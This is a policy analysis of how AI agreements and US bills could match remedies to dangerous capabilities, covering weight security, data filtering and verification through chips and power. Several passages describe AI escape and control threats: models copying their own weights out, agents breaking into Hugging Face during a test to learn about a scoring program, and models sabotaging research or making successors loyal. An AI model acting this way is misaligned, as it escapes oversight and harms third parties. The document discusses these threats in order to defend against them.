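The argument for capable models is even weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, and that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. Many of the defences Toner lists, such as protective equipment, DNA screening and disease monitoring, depend more on money and law than on the newest AI.

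Suppose biological defences take 36 months instead of 12, and the follower still publishes in month 8. The eight-month lag is an assumption, since AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other abilities. The leader's limits would then leave 28 months of exposure before the defences are ready. The attack rates based on Righetti's figures are 0.002 to 0.06 extra attacks a year without safeguards, or about 0.005 to 0.14 over the 28 months. At 2.5 million deaths per attack, the expected toll is roughly 12,000 to 350,000 deaths.

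Release rules also become less reliable over a period this long. If five developers hold such a model for 28 months, each with the same 5 percent annual risk, the chance that at least one set of weights gets out is about 45 percent. If a halt kept the capability with the leader alone, it would be about 11 percent. This difference might justify a general halt for a capability that could start an epidemic, even though it would do little for a cyber capability.

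But the halt would have to last 28 months, while the cost of training an equally capable model kept falling. It would be worthwhile only if governments used that time to build the defences, some of which they could build without a halt. Screening DNA orders, for example, was part of the package that forecasters thought could undo most of the extra risk from AI, and it works whichever model the attacker has used.

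## How could an agreement match each trigger to a remedy and check it?

Both a general 28-month halt and release rules that bind every developer would need an agreement between governments. Its drafters would have to decide which response should follow each capability trigger. Many existing proposals attach the same response to very different dangers, but drafters could instead base each response on how the capability causes harm.

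### Four questions for each trigger

For every capability on their list, drafters would need to answer four questions:

1. By what route would the capability hurt people?
2. Which remedy cuts that route?
3. What has to stop if the remedy isn't in place?
4. What ends the restriction?

Most dangerous capabilities have several routes, and each route needs its own answers. Company policies mostly follow the rule "if C and not M, stop", where C is the capability and M is the required protections. Splitting the protections by route gives:

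for each route r: if C opens r and the protection against r is missing, stop the activity that exposes people to r

If M is a single bundle of safeguards, a weak customer filter can stop a training run that endangers nobody. Under the split rule, a weak filter stops the release, and an insecure test environment stops training runs whose models could escape from it.

Drafters can easily forget the fourth question. A restriction with no stated end may become permanent, or it may end when the company loses patience. For example, Anthropic alone decided when to stop withholding Mythos Preview. It would be better to tie the end of a restriction to a test that outsiders carry out, or to a change in the world that makes the capability less dangerous.

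The table applies the questions to three capabilities. In self-directed replication, a model copies its own weights to computers nobody gave it and keeps running there.

| Capability | Route to harm | Remedy | If the remedy is missing | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A customer asks for help | Filters that hold up against experts; vetted access for biologists | No general release | Outside testers can't beat the safeguards in an agreed number of hours |
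| Help with biological weapons | Someone steals the weights | Security at RAND's third level or higher | Take the existing model offline and train no stronger one | Hired attackers fail to reach the weights |
| Autonomous cyberattack | A criminal directs the model | Vetted access and account monitoring | No release of the advanced cyber functions | Defenders have fixed most of the serious flaws, or equal models are already free to download |
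| Autonomous cyberattack | The model attacks during a test or training run | Isolation, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the model | Stop every run in which the model can use tools | The developer has repaired the isolation and outside testers can't get through it |
| Self-directed replication | The model copies itself out of the company | Isolation, limits on outgoing data, and no access to its own weights | Stop those runs and train nothing more capable | Outsiders confirm that the developer can contain the model and that it doesn't try to leave |
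| Self-directed replication | Someone downloads the model and sets it loose | A ban on publishing the weights | No release of the weights | Hosting companies can find and shut down unauthorised copies |

A training halt appears in two of the six rows, for different reasons. In the row on theft, it keeps the developer from creating something more valuable to steal. In the row on a model copying itself, it applies because a developer that can't contain its current model has little reason to expect to contain a stronger one. In both cases, the developer can end the halt by fixing the problem.

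The rule only works for routes to harm that somebody has thought of, and Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate them all. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scoring program, which few people would have thought to list beforehand. An agreement therefore needs a default response to unforeseen dangers. The simplest is to stop only the activity in which the danger appeared until investigators understand it.

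### Between a halt and a limit on customers

Several remedies in the table are neither training halts in the usual sense nor ordinary limits on customers.

Requiring developers to meet a security standard before they continue training halts training only until they meet it. This could also help with international competition. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign states, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. They think the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed down while rushing to improve security. The agreement should name the attackers the company must be able to stop. A list of security products would be easier to check, but a company could buy everything on it and still be vulnerable.

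A ban on publishing weights leaves the developer free to keep training the model, use it internally and sell access to it. The ban suits a model that could help with biological weapons, but it doesn't stop customers from getting past the filters or the model from escaping. It should lapse once equally capable models are freely available.

Limits on internal deployment can depend on a model's age. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies do research on better AI only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its aims. To enforce the limit, auditors would have to look at a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be useful, but companies could exploit them.

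As a side effect, the nine-month limit would probably give the public new models before the company's researchers could use them. Lifland and colleagues like this because it gives society time to respond. For a model with a weapons capability, though, the order should be reversed, since criminals could be using the model while the researchers wait. A waiting period for staff therefore doesn't replace safeguards at release.

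### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer could also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material by filtering it out of the text before pretraining starts, because removing an ability from a finished model tends to work badly.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, the researchers first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged suspicious documents by keyword, then used a classifier to help decide which ones to drop. The filtered models performed much worse on the topics used as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

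The researchers then tested whether someone who had downloaded the weights could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this retraining, outperforming existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining by more than a factor of ten.

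It has an important gap, however, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right papers could get help understanding them.

Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It filtered out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

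(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Other abilities hardly changed. But the model was close to guessing from the start, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose, and the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a leading model.

Both experiments used far smaller models than the ones that set off today's triggers. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and test questions don't measure whether someone could succeed in a laboratory. Filtering also seems poorly suited to cyber, because a model that can write and repair software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. Self-directed replication leaves even less to filter, since copying files and renting servers are everyday tasks.

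Filtering also requires new training runs. A developer whose existing model contains too much knowledge about viruses would have to pretrain a replacement, which a strict halt would forbid. An agreement could exempt replacement runs of the same size that use filtered data. Inspectors would then have to search the data for dangerous material and test the finished model, preferably by trying to teach it that material.

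### What inspectors can see from chips and power

Research on checking AI agreements has mostly focused on large training runs. Computing power is easier to regulate than ideas because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", in the words of a paper quoted by Scholefield and colleagues. Large runs need many specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity.

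Consider a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A leading chip from 2022 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. The number of chips is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would allow, needs only 320 such chips and less than half a megawatt. The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. A run of that size needs 32 chips, which could fit in a rented room.

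*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to find forbidden training runs and secret data centres. Some, like satellite images, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others, like inspections, need its permission, and some depend on rules about the chips.

A satellite can find a data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. To get around this during a temporary pause, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, and having auditors with access to the companies check that they do. If governments wanted an international pause quickly and had prepared nothing, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while.

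*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. If one layer misses a violation, another can still catch it. But the technical layers need a lot of research before governments could depend on them.

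Governments also need to know where the chips are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware his company's chips were being diverted to China through the firm Megaspeed. If the largest chip maker can lose track of its products, inspectors shouldn't assume that their list of data centres is complete.

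### What inspectors would have to check for limits on use

Limits on use raise three separate matters: whom the developer serves, how well its safeguards work, and whether anyone has moved the weights.

Safeguards on a public model are probably the easiest of these to check. Without satellites or access to a data centre, an inspector can open an account and try to get forbidden help, much as FAR.AI's researchers did with Grok and Gemini. But a good result is hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Finding a hole proves that the safeguard is weak, but an inspector who finds none may not have looked long enough.

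Checking customers is harder, and arithmetic explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a hidden training run uses 10 percent of a company's chips. If inspectors can tell what a chip is doing, a random check of 30 chips has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of them:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Suppose a company has vetted 10,000 users and wrongly approved ten of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, inspectors would have to investigate about 2,600 users. Each investigation would also take much longer than inspecting a chip, because inspectors would have to find out who the user really is and what they want. A limit on use can fail because of a single bad account, whereas a training violation involves a large run.

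The weights are the hardest to track. Everyone can see if they are published, but a secret copy may leave no obvious trace, and a few portable drives can hold several terabytes. Inspectors could check the limits on outgoing data, examine access records and interview staff, but they could never prove that no other copy exists.

Still, large-scale use also leaves physical traces, because a company that serves millions of people needs many chips, just as a training run does. Baker and colleagues designed their checks with large deployments in mind as well. Inspectors could find a large unlicensed service, but they would be much less likely to find one attacker running a stolen model on a few rented machines, which is the case that matters most for biological weapons.

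### Does easier checking justify a halt?

It can, but only if the halt would prevent the same harm. A rough measure of a remedy's value is:

protection = share of the harm it prevents when developers obey × share of developers who obey

Suppose limits on use prevent 90 percent of misuse when developers obey them, and inspectors can get 60 percent of developers to obey. The limits then prevent 54 percent of the misuse. A training halt would prevent none of the misuse of a model that people already use, even if inspectors could get 95 percent of developers, or all of them, to obey it.

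For a more dangerous model that nobody has trained yet, a halt would prevent all the misuse if everyone obeyed it, so at 95 percent obedience it would prevent 95 percent. That is much more than the 54 percent that limits would prevent, and a government that fears an epidemic might reasonably choose the halt because it can check whether developers obey. If better inspections raised obedience to the limits to 95 percent as well, the limits would prevent about 86 percent of the misuse, and developers could go on training. The argument that a halt is easier to check is therefore partly an argument for funding better ways to check limits on use. These percentages are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them.

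A halt also becomes harder to check over time. At the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, an ability that first took 32,000 chips would take only 2,000 three years later, even if chips got no faster. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions that governments revise compute thresholds every year, or even every couple of months, to keep up. Each revision would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

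The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and to which Lifland belongs, faces the same trade-off over loss of control. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work is. As an example, they give a ceiling of roughly 1 percent existential risk per company per month. With three companies over 18 months, that adds up to:

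1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

They call this threshold enormously high and compare it with a full-speed race that they suppose would carry a 75 percent risk of AI takeover. If the careful approach took 30 months instead of 18, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, so the ceiling would have to fall as the work slowed.

A risk ceiling rewards the right behaviour. For example, if a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, it should stop using that model, and a general slowdown is only part of the answer. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power is cruder, but it treats every company alike and makes cheating easier to prove. The group therefore recommends starting with simple rules and moving towards better ones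 later.

### The bills in Congress

Three American bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the most advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in where they act.

Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. That fits a weapons trigger well, since customers are the main route to harm. Schiff's announcement, published by Targeted News Service, describes the Act more broadly, as oversight of the most dangerous AI "development". A release licence affects development indirectly, because a company is unlikely to spend billions on a model it can't sell. But it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which did their damage during a test.

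The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organisations to do the testing. Officials could still block a dangerous model, but without standards they would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous and how to respond. They could match the remedy to the route, but nothing would require them to.

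The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, covers all three stages. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's testing centre, CAISI, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them, and to keep humans meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

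The sponsors worry about both kinds of danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The draft addresses both concerns. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to contain a model well before its release.

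The timing makes careful matching harder, however, because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would have few of the milder remedies. Jacobs' office describes the emergency power as targeted, for serious and immediate danger, so officials might not use it often. If they did need it because of a model's weapons capability, the order should cover the model's release first.

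None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei's November outline for legislation also covers training, internal use and release. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The outline's other two principles are a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a limit on how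 fast the whole industry advances.

Under this outline, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. The four questions would fit naturally into that process. Without them, an official who found that a model could help with biological weapons might stop its training when blocking its release would have been enough.

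The speed limit is much more closely tied to the danger that AI will take over its own development. It would bar a model significantly more capable than its predecessors from helping to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Because it restricts only that internal use, it would do almost nothing about a customer who wants help making a weapon.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, the testing, the embedded evaluators and the waiting period, though he wants a longer wait. He also agrees that the government should be able to block models. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much different measures would delay the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

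| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay happens once and lets other research continue, while a wait affects research each time a new model arrives. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

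Anthropic delayed because it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks of security work could matter a good deal if it stopped a theft, even if it barely changed the forecast. The value of a restriction therefore depends on which path to harm it is meant to block.

Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much slowing down is necessary. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and America's lead over China is far shorter than that. He would therefore pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

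The group's August proposals mostly apply to training and internal research, and are meant to address existential risk, chiefly from AI that escapes human control. Besides the temporary pause, the nine-month limit and the risk ceiling, they include an option to divide up each company's computing power. At least 70 percent would go to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable.

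That division is designed to address loss of control. It would slow development, but it would also push companies to sell more access to the models they have. If one of those models could help with biological weapons, more access would mean more misuse unless strict safeguards were already in place.

| Proposal | Where it mainly acts | Danger cited |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Dangerous frontier development in general |
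| FRONTIER Act, revised | Testing and reporting, with a power to block models | Risks from frontier models in general |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Training, internal use and release | Models that escape and hack others; threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security |
| Amodei's outline | Training, internal use and release | Biology, cyber, loss of control, runaway self-improvement |
| AI Futures Project, August | Training and internal research | Existential risk |
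| AI Futures Project, December | A pause in AI research, then an international slowdown | Superintelligent AI that nobody knows how to align |

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about capability triggers. Amodei sees promise in an if-then rule that blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. If the fear is that AI research will run out of control, a cap has the advantage that auditors can measure it. But a cap would not suit a weapons trigger, because a company could stay under it and still sell the dangerous model to anyone.
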